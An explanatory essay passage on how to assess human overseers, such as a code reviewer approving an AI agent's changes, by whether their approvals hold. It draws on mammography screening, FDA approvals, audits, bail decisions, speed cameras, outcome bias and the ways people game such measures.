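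Even so, one reader is difficult to judge from real results, because cancer is rare among screened women. UK breast screening readers therefore also take a test called PERFORMS. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes it as compulsory for all of them, with a new set of 60 cases twice a year. The sets contain far more difficult cancers than ordinary work does. A test set also gives results immediately, whereas an interval cancer can take years to appear.

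A test for mammography readers is useful only if it predicts what they do in practice. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen and James, 2020) compared scores on the PERFORMS test with results from the national screening programme. Readers who found more cancers in the test also found more in real life, and those who recalled more women in the test also recalled more in real life. Readers with unusually poor test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for everyone else.

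This difference would be very hard to see in one person's record. A reader who checks 5,000 women's scans in a year would find about 36 cancers at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about six in either direction. The test can therefore identify people who deserve a closer look long before their real results would.

It doesn't replace those results, though. *Test Set Mammography Data Can Reasonably Describe Actual Clinical Reporting* summarises work by Soh, Lee and colleagues, who found reasonable agreement between test sets and ordinary work but warned that tests may overstate how much readers detect. Earlier studies disagreed about whether performance on tests and in ordinary work was related at all. *Correlation between screening mammography interpretive performance on a test set and performance* suggests this may be because they used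 few radiologists or images, and built and scored their tests differently.

Interval cancers are most informative when used to compare whole ways of working. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In one group of the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, assigned it to one or two radiologists based on that score, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to this method or to standard double reading.

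HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers in the first group and 93 in the second. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin, but it didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the true effect could range from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more.

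Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women in both groups. The higher percentage mostly reflects an increase in cancers found at screening, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the percentage would have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the position paper argues that this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

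Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. As at He's company, software took over some of the checking from people, but here there is good evidence that approvals held about as well as before. The researchers assigned women at random, followed them for about two years and counted an outcome that mattered. The result doesn't carry over to code review, where the software, the faults and the way of dividing the work are all different. But the trial shows what kind of evidence a company would need to say that less human review had done no harm.

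### Drugs approved near a deadline

Drugs can also fail years after regulators approve them. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency aims to decide on most applications by fixed deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up just before these deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

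The deadline approvals had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn from the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious type of warning. But such events are rare, so the estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals was 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no significant relationship after correcting them. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and maintained that the association remained. In a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems, this time counting safety alerts as well as withdrawals and serious warnings.

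The dispute matters because so few drugs fail that reclassifying a few can change the result. The pattern could also appear even if nobody rushed, because a drug with an unclear safety record takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble afterwards. A fairer comparison would be with drugs of similar difficulty that the FDA approved shortly after a deadline. Still, a link between time pressure and bad approvals is plausible, and it would fit the finding that Mozilla reviewers with longer queues missed more bugs. If the link is real, the same qualified people make less durable decisions when they are short of time, and checking their credentials would not reveal that.

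### Accounts that companies later correct

An auditor approves a company's accounts by stating that they contain no material misstatement. If the company later has to issue a restatement, which is a corrected version of those accounts, the approval did not hold. Researchers often use restatements as a measure of audit quality.

DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A Review of Archival Auditing Research*, consider restatements strong evidence of a poor audit, but warn that they are rare and that their absence doesn't show that an audit was good. A restatement requires somebody to find the error and the company to admit it, so a company may have a clean record only because nobody has examined it closely.

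Some evidence suggests that restatements measure more than bad luck. *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) used confidential inspections of individual audits, some by the US audit regulator and some by the audit firms themselves. These inspections assess how well the auditors did the work, which is process in Donabedian's sense. Of 15 measures that academics use, restatements were one of only three that were significantly related to both kinds of inspection. An inspection can itself uncover an error and lead to a restatement, which would increase the agreement between inspections and restatements. Even so, few fields have checked an outcome measure of approvals against direct examination of the work.

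### What credentials add

Researchers can rarely compare qualified overseers with unqualified ones, because organisations don't usually let unqualified people approve things. Everyone who signs an audit opinion has a licence, for example, so having one can't explain why some auditors do better than others, though licensing may keep out people who would do badly. Most research is therefore about whether experience, job titles, exam results or measured skill predict outcomes among people who already have the basic qualification.

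Experience helps at the start. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) compared 59 new breast screening readers with 726 experienced ones on the same difficult PERFORMS cases. The new readers found 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers 86%. These are test results rather than later outcomes, but they are relevant because PERFORMS results are linked to real detection. They don't show that a reader with 20 years' experience is better than one with ten. The experienced group may also have done better partly because weaker readers had left.

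*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* compares years of experience with a direct test in a small group of 41 mammogram readers. The share of cancers readers found in a test set had a correlation of 0.69 with how much their real detection rate changed around the time they started taking such tests. Years of reading mammograms had a correlation of only 0.37 with that change.

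Professional titles seem to matter less than training for the task. In the UK, radiologists, who are doctors, share the work of reading mammograms with radiographers, who are not. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that these radiographers have advanced training, typically to master's level, and take the same PERFORMS test as the radiologists. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (2023), by Chen, James and colleagues, compared the two groups' real screening results and found no meaningful difference in how many cancers they detected. Both groups had to qualify, so this doesn't show that credentials are useless, but an employer would gain little by preferring a medical degree for this task.

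A simple comparison by status would be misleading at Mozilla, where Kucera and colleagues found that changes written by employees had 21% higher odds of causing a regression than changes written by outside contributors. Senior developers explained that employees take on more complex work with tighter deadlines, and that reviewers check outsiders' code more strictly. These figures cover people who write code rather than those who review it, but comparisons of reviewers can mislead in the same way if an organisation sends the hardest cases to its best people.

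Mozilla also used a credential to decide who could approve risky changes. In the period Kononenko and colleagues studied, changes that affected the core of the system needed a "super review" from one of about 30 highly experienced developers. These changes were about 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a bug than others of similar size, even though one would expect them to be riskier. The extra review may have helped as much as the reviewer's seniority, and the data can't separate the two. Still, the difference is much larger than the one for ordinary reviewing experience, which suggests that senior sign-off can be useful when an organisation reserves it for a few important decisions.

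Exams can predict outcomes too. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied newly trained hospital doctors in the United States in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were about 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' overall ratings of the doctors' competence at the end of training showed no such relationship. That is a warning for employers who rely on references, although the exam result is a modest average difference and a poor guide to any one doctor.

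The most striking results come from rating the work directly. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (Birkmeyer et al., 2013), 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The researchers compared these ratings with the outcomes of more than 10,000 patients.

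| Outcome, adjusted for patients' risk | Top quarter for skill | Bottom quarter for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Patients who died | 0.05% | 0.26% |

The highly rated surgeons did far more of these operations each year, but they had not practised for longer and were no more likely to have completed specialist training. Frequent practice at a task may therefore be a better credential than years in the job, although good surgeons may also attract more patients. The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 20 surgeons and each chose which video to send. The raters could still see something that a CV would not have shown.

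An employer could assess the engineer at the online shop in a similar way, by asking experienced colleagues to rate a few of the engineer's reviews without knowing who wrote them. This would take days rather than the years needed to collect enough failures. But the ratings might predict some outcomes and not others. Scally and colleagues (2016) followed up the Michigan surgeons' patients in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* and found that the ratings did not predict how much weight patients had lost after a year. Skill with the instruments affected whether the operation went safely, but the lasting benefit seems to have depended on other things.

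## How much of the outcome is the overseer's doing?

Whether a decision holds depends on the overseer's judgment, but also on how difficult the case was, when the overseer stepped in, what other people did, and luck. An assessor can correct for much of this, but often lacks the information to do so.

### Some overseers get harder cases

Suppose two overseers, A and B, each approve 100 changes, and a colleague has sorted the changes into easy and hard ones.

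| Overseer | Easy changes that failed | Hard changes that failed | All changes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 80 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

B did as well as A on easy changes and slightly better on hard ones. B's overall failure rate is about twice A's only because most of B's changes were hard.

Risk adjustment deals with this by comparing each overseer's failures with the number expected for cases of the same difficulty. Across both overseers, 5% of easy changes and 26% of hard changes failed. At those rates, A would be expected to have 80 × 5% + 20 × 26% = 9.2 failures, and B 20 × 5% + 80 × 26% = 21.8. Dividing observed failures by expected failures gives 10 / 9.2 = 1.09 for A and 21 / 21.8 = 0.96 for B. A ratio above 1 means more failures than expected, so B now looks slightly better, although a gap this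 small could easily be chance.

Hospitals use the same ratio to compare deaths. *Direct risk standardisation* describes a simple way to calculate it when many things affect the risk. A statistical model fitted to data from all the hospitals estimates each patient's probability of dying, and the sum of these probabilities over a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths. A software company could do the same using the size of each change and the past defects in the files it modifies.

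Two overseers' ratios aren't strictly comparable under this method, because each overseer's expected number depends on their own mix of cases. Suppose two other overseers both have failure rates of 10% on easy changes and 26% on hard ones. If one had A's mix of cases, they would have 13.2 failures against an expected 9.2, a ratio of 1.43. If the other had B's mix, they would have 22.8 against 21.8, a ratio of 1.05. The first would look much worse, even though they perform identically on each kind of change. The assessor can avoid this by applying each overseer's own failure rates to a common mix. If half the changes were easy and half hard, A's rate would be 17.5% and B's 15%. But this requires enough cases of every kind from every overseer, and A has only 20 hard ones.

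Both methods also compare overseers only with one another. If A and B both miss faults that a competent reviewer would catch, their ratios will still be close to 1.

Difficulty that nobody recorded is a more serious problem. Perhaps A's hard changes were the hardest in that category. If they had a 30% chance of failing under a typical reviewer, rather than 26%, A's expected number would be 10 and the ratio would be 1. It is worth working out how large a hidden difference would change the verdict. Here, four percentage points would be enough, so the ratios are weak evidence that B is better.

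An assessor can also adjust for too much. Large changes fail more often, but if the engineer could have told the AI agent to split a large change into small ones, its size is partly the engineer's doing, and adjusting for it would excuse a mistake. The safest things to adjust for are those settled before the overseer got involved.

### Fixes tend to follow bad periods

An assessor often judges a fix by comparing the system before and after it. People tend to order fixes after unusually bad periods, so regression to the mean can make a fix look better than it is.

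The effect can be large. Suppose the online shop runs 100 services, each of which averages two failures a quarter, purely at random. In a typical quarter, about five of the services will have five or more failures. If the engineer orders fixes for those services and the fixes do nothing, failures will still fall from about 5.4 per service to about two in the next quarter, a drop of 63%.

Road safety researchers have measured this effect for speed cameras. Britain's national camera programme required sites to have had a certain number of recent collisions, and the official evaluation often used much of the same period as its baseline. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews an attempt to correct for the effect at 216 urban sites. The table shows the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions.

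| Type of camera | After allowing for the general trend | After also allowing for regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile | 51.6% | 17.6% |

For every 100 such collisions that the baseline and trend predicted at the mobile sites, about 48 happened. The corrected figures imply that about 59 would have happened without any cameras. So regression to the mean accounts for about 41 of the 52 predicted collisions that didn't happen, or four-fifths. At the fixed sites, it accounts for about half.

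The researchers used Empirical Bayes, which estimates a site's normal rate as a weighted average of its own record and the average for similar sites, much like the shrinkage used for small samples. If a service at the online shop had six failures last quarter and similar services averaged two, giving both figures equal weight would put its normal rate at four. Three failures in the quarter after a fix would then be a 25% improvement rather than 50%.

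The method depends on choosing the right sites for comparison. For the cameras, the researchers used ordinary stretches of road in six counties. Allsop objects that engineers and police chose camera sites partly for their history of speed-related collisions, so the normal collision rate at those sites was probably higher than on ordinary roads. If so, the correction was too large, and the cameras did more good than the table suggests.

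A simple check is to compare the baseline with earlier years. Four local road safety partnerships had figures for serious casualties or collisions in the three years before their baseline periods. The total rose from 757 in those years to 910 in the baseline periods, while national numbers were falling. Allsop calculates that without the effect of selection, the baseline total would have been about 681, so about a quarter of the 910 may have been bad luck. These partnerships weren't a representative sample, but the check needs only older records, which many organisations already have.

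Allsop judges that fixed urban cameras cut deaths and serious injuries at their sites by 35 to 40%, and mobile urban cameras by 15 to 30%. These reductions are smaller than a simple comparison suggested.

No standard discount would be right everywhere. According to a review by Newcastle University statisticians, published in the York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025), casualties fell by 32% at 56 mobile camera sites in Northumbria, but only 7% was due to the cameras. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, casualties fell by 28%, of which the cameras accounted for 20%. In the statisticians' latest analysis, of about 50 sites in North Yorkshire and York, the estimated reduction was 36% after allowing for regression to the mean and trend.

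Another remedy is to compare the places that were fixed with others that had an equally bad period but got no fix. A study of 77 camera sites in London, also described by Allsop, matched each with a site that had a similar collision history, traffic flow and length. It attributed a 21% fall in fatal and serious collisions to the cameras. A company that can't repair everything at once could compare the services it fixed first with equally troubled ones still waiting.

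The same problem arises when an assessor checks whether a failure returned instead of comparing failure rates. If a failure happens at random about once every two years, a useless fix has an 88% chance of holding for 90 days and a 61% chance of holding for a year. The assessor therefore needs to know how often the failure used to happen before giving anyone credit for its absence.

Regression to the mean affects judgments about people too. If a manager sends last quarter's three worst reviewers on a course, their results will probably improve even if the course was useless.

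### Blocked cases have no outcome

When an overseer blocks something, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. This is selective observation, and bail decisions provide the standard example.

In the United States, judges' bail decisions affect whether a defendant goes home to await trial. A released defendant might miss the court date or commit another crime, but a detained one has little chance to do either. The outcomes that researchers can observe are therefore a result of the judges' choices, as Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

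Suppose two judges each handle 100 defendants, and count it as a failure if a released defendant misses court or commits a crime.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 10 | 40 |
| Released, no failure | 72 | 54 |
| Released, failure | 18 | 6 |

The failure rate among released defendants is 20% for the lenient judge and 10% for the strict one. But a judge could have a perfect record by releasing only the safest defendant, so the lower rate doesn't show that the strict judge is better at telling who is dangerous. An engineer who rejects most changes will also let few failures through.

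If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the two groups of defendants will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so any hidden difference in difficulty will be due to chance. In this example, the strict judge had 12 fewer failures and released 18 fewer people who caused no trouble. Because the groups were alike, the strict judge must have detained about 18 more people who would have caused no trouble than the lenient judge did. The assessor can work this out without knowing what any particular detained person would have done.

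D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a more general version of this result, proved by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a needless detention is c times as bad as a failure by someone released. The difference in total cost between two randomly assigned judges is then:

(1 + c) × difference in failures − c × difference in releases

For the strict judge compared with the lenient one, this is (1 + c) × (−12) − c × (−30), or 18c − 12. The strict judge did better overall if c is less than two-thirds. Someone who thinks a needless detention is as bad as a failure (c = 1) should prefer the lenient judge. We can't determine from the data how bad each mistake is, and the two mistakes harm different people.

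Researchers have used a method called contraction to compare skill at a given level of strictness. They take the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and have an algorithm rank them by risk. They then remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and count the remaining failures. In the example, the algorithm would remove 30 of the 90 people released. Random removal would leave about 12 failures. If the algorithm left only five, it would have done slightly better than the strict judge, who had six. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used contraction to show that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

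Contraction can test only a stricter policy, because nobody knows how the people already detained would have behaved. D'Amour had the same problem when he advised a company that made small loans. When an officer had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower repaid, but he had no outcome to check when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

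In such cases, an assessor can only calculate a range. Suppose an algorithm would have released five of the ten people the lenient judge detained. If all five would have failed, the algorithm's decisions about them cost 5 more than the judge's. If none would have, they cost 5c less. The range for the difference in total cost is therefore 5 × (1 + c) wide. Combining the records of several randomly assigned judges can narrow it, since one judge may have released the sort of person another detained.

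Random assignment shows how many more needless detentions one judge made than another, but not how many either made in total. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there is no record of how those defendants would behave if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) suggests treating consistent refusals to release as correct when there is reason to believe that the consistency comes from expertise. That is reasonable in some cases, but it would hide any mistake that all the judges share.

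More recent methods haven't removed the difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) again gives ranges when judges can see more than the record contains. Getting a single answer requires assuming that released and detained defendants who look alike in the record would have behaved alike, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The first assumption is false when a judge notices something alarming in the courtroom.

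A further assumption is that the decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This may be roughly true of bail, but it is often false in software, where a change one engineer approves can break a change another engineer approved.

The online shop could still randomly assign each change to a reviewer from among the engineers who know the service. Choosing from all its engineers would make the comparison cleaner but send some reviews to people who don't understand the code. The shop could also run a random sample of rejected changes on a copy of the site. This would reveal some needless rejections, but not how the changes would have performed with real customers over several months.

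### Other people and events affect the result

The psychologist James Reason compared a system's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each safeguard has holes that open and close at random, and that harm occurs when the holes line up. A fault that gets past an engineer may also have got past automated tests, a second reviewer and the monitoring that should have caught it early.

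It is hard to judge one reviewer from a joint result. Suppose two reviewers check every change, and each independently misses 20% of faults. Together they miss 4%. If someone who misses 40% replaces one of them, the pair will miss 8%. Judged by the joint result, the remaining reviewer will seem to fail twice as often, even though their work is as good as before. If reviewers record their verdicts before seeing each other's, the assessor can see who raised the problem. If that is impractical, rotating the pairs gives some idea of how much each reviewer contributes. But if all the reviewers miss the same kind of fault, neither method will reveal it.

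An approved change can also fail because of a later change by someone else. Suppose the engineer approves a sound payment check, and six months later a colleague changes the format of order numbers, so the check stops working. The failure should count against the approval of the colleague's change if a review could have caught the problem. An assessor can often trace the fault to the change that introduced it.

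Tracing works less well when several events combine, as they did in Microsoft's November outage. Even if the July approval was a mistake, the people who planned the maintenance and moved the Teams traffic might share responsibility. Dividing blame into percentages that add up to 100 is more precise than the facts allow, since removing any one of several causes might have prevented the failure.

Failures can also become rarer because people use a system less. If the number of card payments halves, double charges will probably halve too, even if nobody fixed the cause. Counting failures per 1,000 payments corrects for this in simple cases. It works badly for failures that appear only under heavy load, because a fall in use might eliminate them.

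The speed cameras illustrate several of these problems. At 62 British sites that Allsop discusses, researchers estimated that about 5% of traffic had moved to other roads to avoid the cameras. In a West London project, the main roads had 226 fewer fatal and serious collisions over three years than trends in the rest of London would have predicted. But the smaller roads had about 75 more than expected, some of which may have come from drivers avoiding the cameras. Cameras at traffic lights, which the project had installed at the same time, accounted for 36 of the prevented collisions. Subtracting both figures leaves about 115 for the speed cameras, roughly half the original number. Looking at the whole road network also reduced regression to the mean, because unusually bad and unusually good stretches balanced out.

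In the bail cases, even a block may be only partly the overseer's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that judges often set a sum of money, and a defendant who can't raise it may stay in jail. Two judges who set the same amounts could therefore have different detention rates because one sees poorer defendants.

### Does most of the outcome belong to the system?

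Some people think individual overseers have too little influence on results to be judged this way. In a passage quoted by the Deming Institute, W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who greatly influenced quality management, estimated from experience that 94% of troubles and possibilities for improvement belong to the system and 6% are "special". His principles for managers, listed in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, include abolishing annual and merit ratings.

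Reason made a related argument about safety. *It is time to talk about people* describes his distinction between a person approach, which blames whoever was closest to the error, and a system approach, which considers everything that contributed to it. Blame may be satisfying, but it can leave the cause in place. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises his view that treating errors as moral failings separates them from their context, which makes it harder to find the conditions that lead one person after another to make the same mistake. If three engineers in a row approve faulty payment code because the shop has no realistic way to test payments, replacing the third engineer won't fix the problem.

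This is a good argument for looking at the system first, but the 94% is a rough personal estimate rather than a measurement, and even an exact figure wouldn't settle the question. Suppose two engineers each approve 100 changes, and ten of each engineer's changes fail because of faults that nobody could have found with the shop's tools. One engineer also misses one fault that could have been found, and the other misses three. The system then accounts for 20 of the 24 failures, or 83%, but one engineer still missed three times as many avoidable faults as the other. The system's share makes this difference harder to detect, because the assessor sees 11 failures against 13 unless someone separates out the avoidable ones.

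Deming describes the system as management's responsibility, so his estimate still leaves someone responsible for the 94%. At the online shop, refusing to pay for realistic payment tests was also a decision, and repeated payment failures are evidence about it. The estimate may therefore be a reason to judge managers by whether their decisions hold, and to be more cautious about judging the engineers under them.

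Evidence also suggests that individuals differ in lasting ways. Breast screening readers' test scores are linked to their real detection rates, and the Michigan surgeons' skill ratings are linked to their patients' complications. Both links would be unlikely if individuals differed only by luck, though good surgeons may also work in better hospitals.

The evidence from judges is more mixed. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will cause trouble, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This suggests that bad luck isn't the only cause, but many judges could be making the same mistakes because they share training or information. Mullainathan, an economist who worked on *The Selective Labels Problem*, writes that judges differ greatly in how they treat the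 same type of defendant, but also that the same judge varies from day to day. If most of the variation is from day to day, a judge's record in one year will be a poor guide to the next.

An assessor can test this by randomly splitting each overseer's decisions into two halves, adjusting both for difficulty, and checking whether the overseers who did well in one half also did well in the other. If they didn't, the ranking is mostly noise. If they did, the differences are repeatable, but they may come from lasting circumstances such as a better team or an easier service. The best evidence comes from engineers who move to a new service, because a difference that persists after the move is probably due to the engineer.

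### A sound decision can turn out badly

Even if an assessor allows for difficulty, timing and other people's influence, some luck will remain. People tend to let it affect how they rate a decision, an error called outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, so the result was not evidence of the decision's quality.

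In another of their experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was betting on cards for both of them. In one version, the classmate first drew from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of winning cards, then switched to an ordinary deck in which half the cards won. Switching made more sense after a loss, which suggested that the mystery deck was poor, than after a win. But students who changed their minds about letting the classmate choose again mostly favored the luckier classmate, who had made the worse decision. Of these students, 13 of 14 became more willing after two wins, and 12 of 15 became less willing after two losses.

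*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count were substantially biased, so telling assessors to ignore luck probably won't be enough.

Outcomes are still reasonable evidence in many cases. Baron and Hershey point out that an assessor often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and a bad result can then suggest that the risk was visible. This matters especially when people have a motive to hide what they knew. But one result is usually weak evidence. Suppose one engineer in ten is careless, and 8% of a careless engineer's approvals fail, compared with 4% of a careful one's. After a single failure, the chance that the engineer who approved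 the work is careless rises from 10% to only about 18%.

Over many decisions, luck tends to even out. In 200 approvals, the careful engineer would have about eight failures and the careless one about 16, and chance would typically move either figure by three or four. This is the main reason to judge overseers by a long record rather than by their most memorable failure. Judging by a long record works if the decisions are similar and luck in one is mostly independent of luck in the others.

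Averaging doesn't help when the same piece of bad luck affects many decisions, such as when one faulty deployment undoes 20 fixes. It also doesn't help when an overseer always gets harder cases than the records show, because more data then only makes the assessor more confident in the wrong answer.

Rare disasters are another exception. Suppose an engineer never checks that the shop's backups work before approving a database change, and this causes a disaster once in 1,000 changes. After 200 changes, the engineer has an 82% chance of a perfect record, and will probably have worked faster than a colleague who checks every time. For decisions like this, an assessor has to examine the reasoning, because waiting for the outcomes would take too long and could allow a disaster to happen.

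Knowing the outcome can also distort the count of escaped failures, because someone must decide afterwards whether the review could have caught each one. Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments by Baruch Fischhoff on hindsight bias, in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to others. An assessor who knows about the missing payment check may similarly find it hard to believe that a careful reader could have overlooked it.

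A better test is to give the old change to several other engineers, mixed in with changes that held, without telling them which ones failed. If four out of five notice the missing check, it is fair to count the failure against the original reviewer. If only one does, the fault was probably hard to see. The engineers would need the same information and about as much time as the original reviewer had, so it helps if overseers, when they make a decision, briefly record what they checked and what worried them.

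## How can overseers game a durability measure?

If an overseer's pay or reputation depends on how many decisions hold, the overseer can improve the record without making better decisions, either by changing what gets counted or by avoiding the decisions most likely to fail. Bevan and Hood describe such gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

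A measure that works on old records may therefore stop working once people know about it. Bevan and Hood give an extreme example. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statisticians later found a method that would have identified him in 1988 when applied to the old data. But if he had known that the method was in use and how many deaths would trigger an alarm, he would probably have stayed below that number.

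### Why rewarding one result can harm others

Rewards can cause problems even when nobody cheats. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker decides how to divide their effort among the tasks.

Suppose the engineer at the online shop has ten hours a week for two tasks: checking proposed changes for faults, and helping developers turn risky but valuable proposals into safe ones. An hour of either is equally tiring. Let α₁ be the extra pay for a little more effort on checking, and α₂ the extra pay for a little more effort on helping. The engineer has a reason to do some of each only if

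α₁ = α₂

If the shop needs the engineer both to review changes and to help others, an extra hour on either task must earn the same pay. Otherwise, the engineer could earn more for the same effort by moving an hour to the better-paid task. The shop can measure whether approved changes hold, but it can't measure how much good the help did, so the bonus rate for help, α₂, is zero. The bonus rate for durability, α₁, must then be zero too. The engineer should therefore get a fixed wage with no bonus for durability, even if the shop can measure durability perfectly.

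This result depends on some strong assumptions. The engineer must be willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus, and effort on one task must be a perfect substitute for effort on the other. Some bonus may be worthwhile if the tasks compete less, and the case for one is stronger still if one task makes the other easier. For example, close checking might show the engineer how to rescue a risky proposal, and then a reward for durability could improve performance on both tasks. A durability bonus may therefore still be worthwhile in some cases, but an employer should first ask what else the overseer does and whether the bonus would harm that work.

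A durability measure can suffer from two different problems that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe in teaching. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Such teachers may still teach the tested skills well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who produced false scores by giving her students the answers to improve her own rating.

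### Six ways to improve the figure

| What the overseer does | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't report a recurrence | Recurrence proportion | The failure continues, and nobody learns that the fix didn't work |
| Reports it as a new failure | Recurrence proportion | Investigators start again without knowing what has already failed |
| Narrows the rule for what counts as the same failure | Recurrence proportion, for everyone judged by the rule | Related failures get less attention, and comparisons with earlier years become misleading |
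| Passes hard cases to others | Escaped-failure rate | Hard cases wait longer, or go to someone less suitable |
| Refuses anything doubtful | Escaped-failure rate | The organisation loses useful changes |
| Fixes a failure by removing a useful function | Recurrence proportion and time to recurrence | Users lose the function |

An engineer with four recurrences in 40 fixes can cut the recorded recurrence rate from 10% to 5% by labeling just two of them as new failures. An engineer can also refuse risky changes. Suppose five of 100 proposed changes would fail, and the engineer refuses the 40 that look riskiest, including four of those five. The escaped-failure rate falls from 5% to 1.7%, but the shop loses 36 changes that would have worked.

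Removing a function is the hardest of these to recognise as gaming. The engineer could stop the double charges permanently by turning off the automatic retry of failed payments. Customers would then have to start again whenever their bank's connection dropped, and some would give up. But if hardly anyone needed the retry, removing it might be the best fix. Handing a hard change to a colleague can also be good judgment if the colleague knows the service better.

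### Hidden and relabelled failures

Unreported workplace injuries closely parallel unreported recurrences, because some employers pay bonuses for low injury rates. A worker who reports an injury can then lose money, and so can the rest of the team if the bonus depends on the team's record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had schemes that rewarded low injury rates, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012).

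GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found little research on how much this reduces reporting, although several experts linked certain schemes to reporting. If workers do hide injuries, the damage extends beyond the company, because OSHA, the federal safety regulator, uses employers' injury records to decide where to focus enforcement.

England's National Health Service provides better evidence. From 2001, the government published star ratings for its organisations, based on targets such as waiting times, and managers of those that did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. One target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of the trusts that run ambulances. The proportion of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also ranged from under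 10% to over 50%, which shows how much freedom a loose definition can leave, though some of the variation may have been innocent.

Official figures for 2004/05 showed that emergency departments met their four-hour target for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had spent less than four hours there. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others met a separate target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

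Some of the improvement was probably real. The National Audit Office found that patients became more satisfied as emergency departments got faster. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting over a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood conclude that we don't know how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data.

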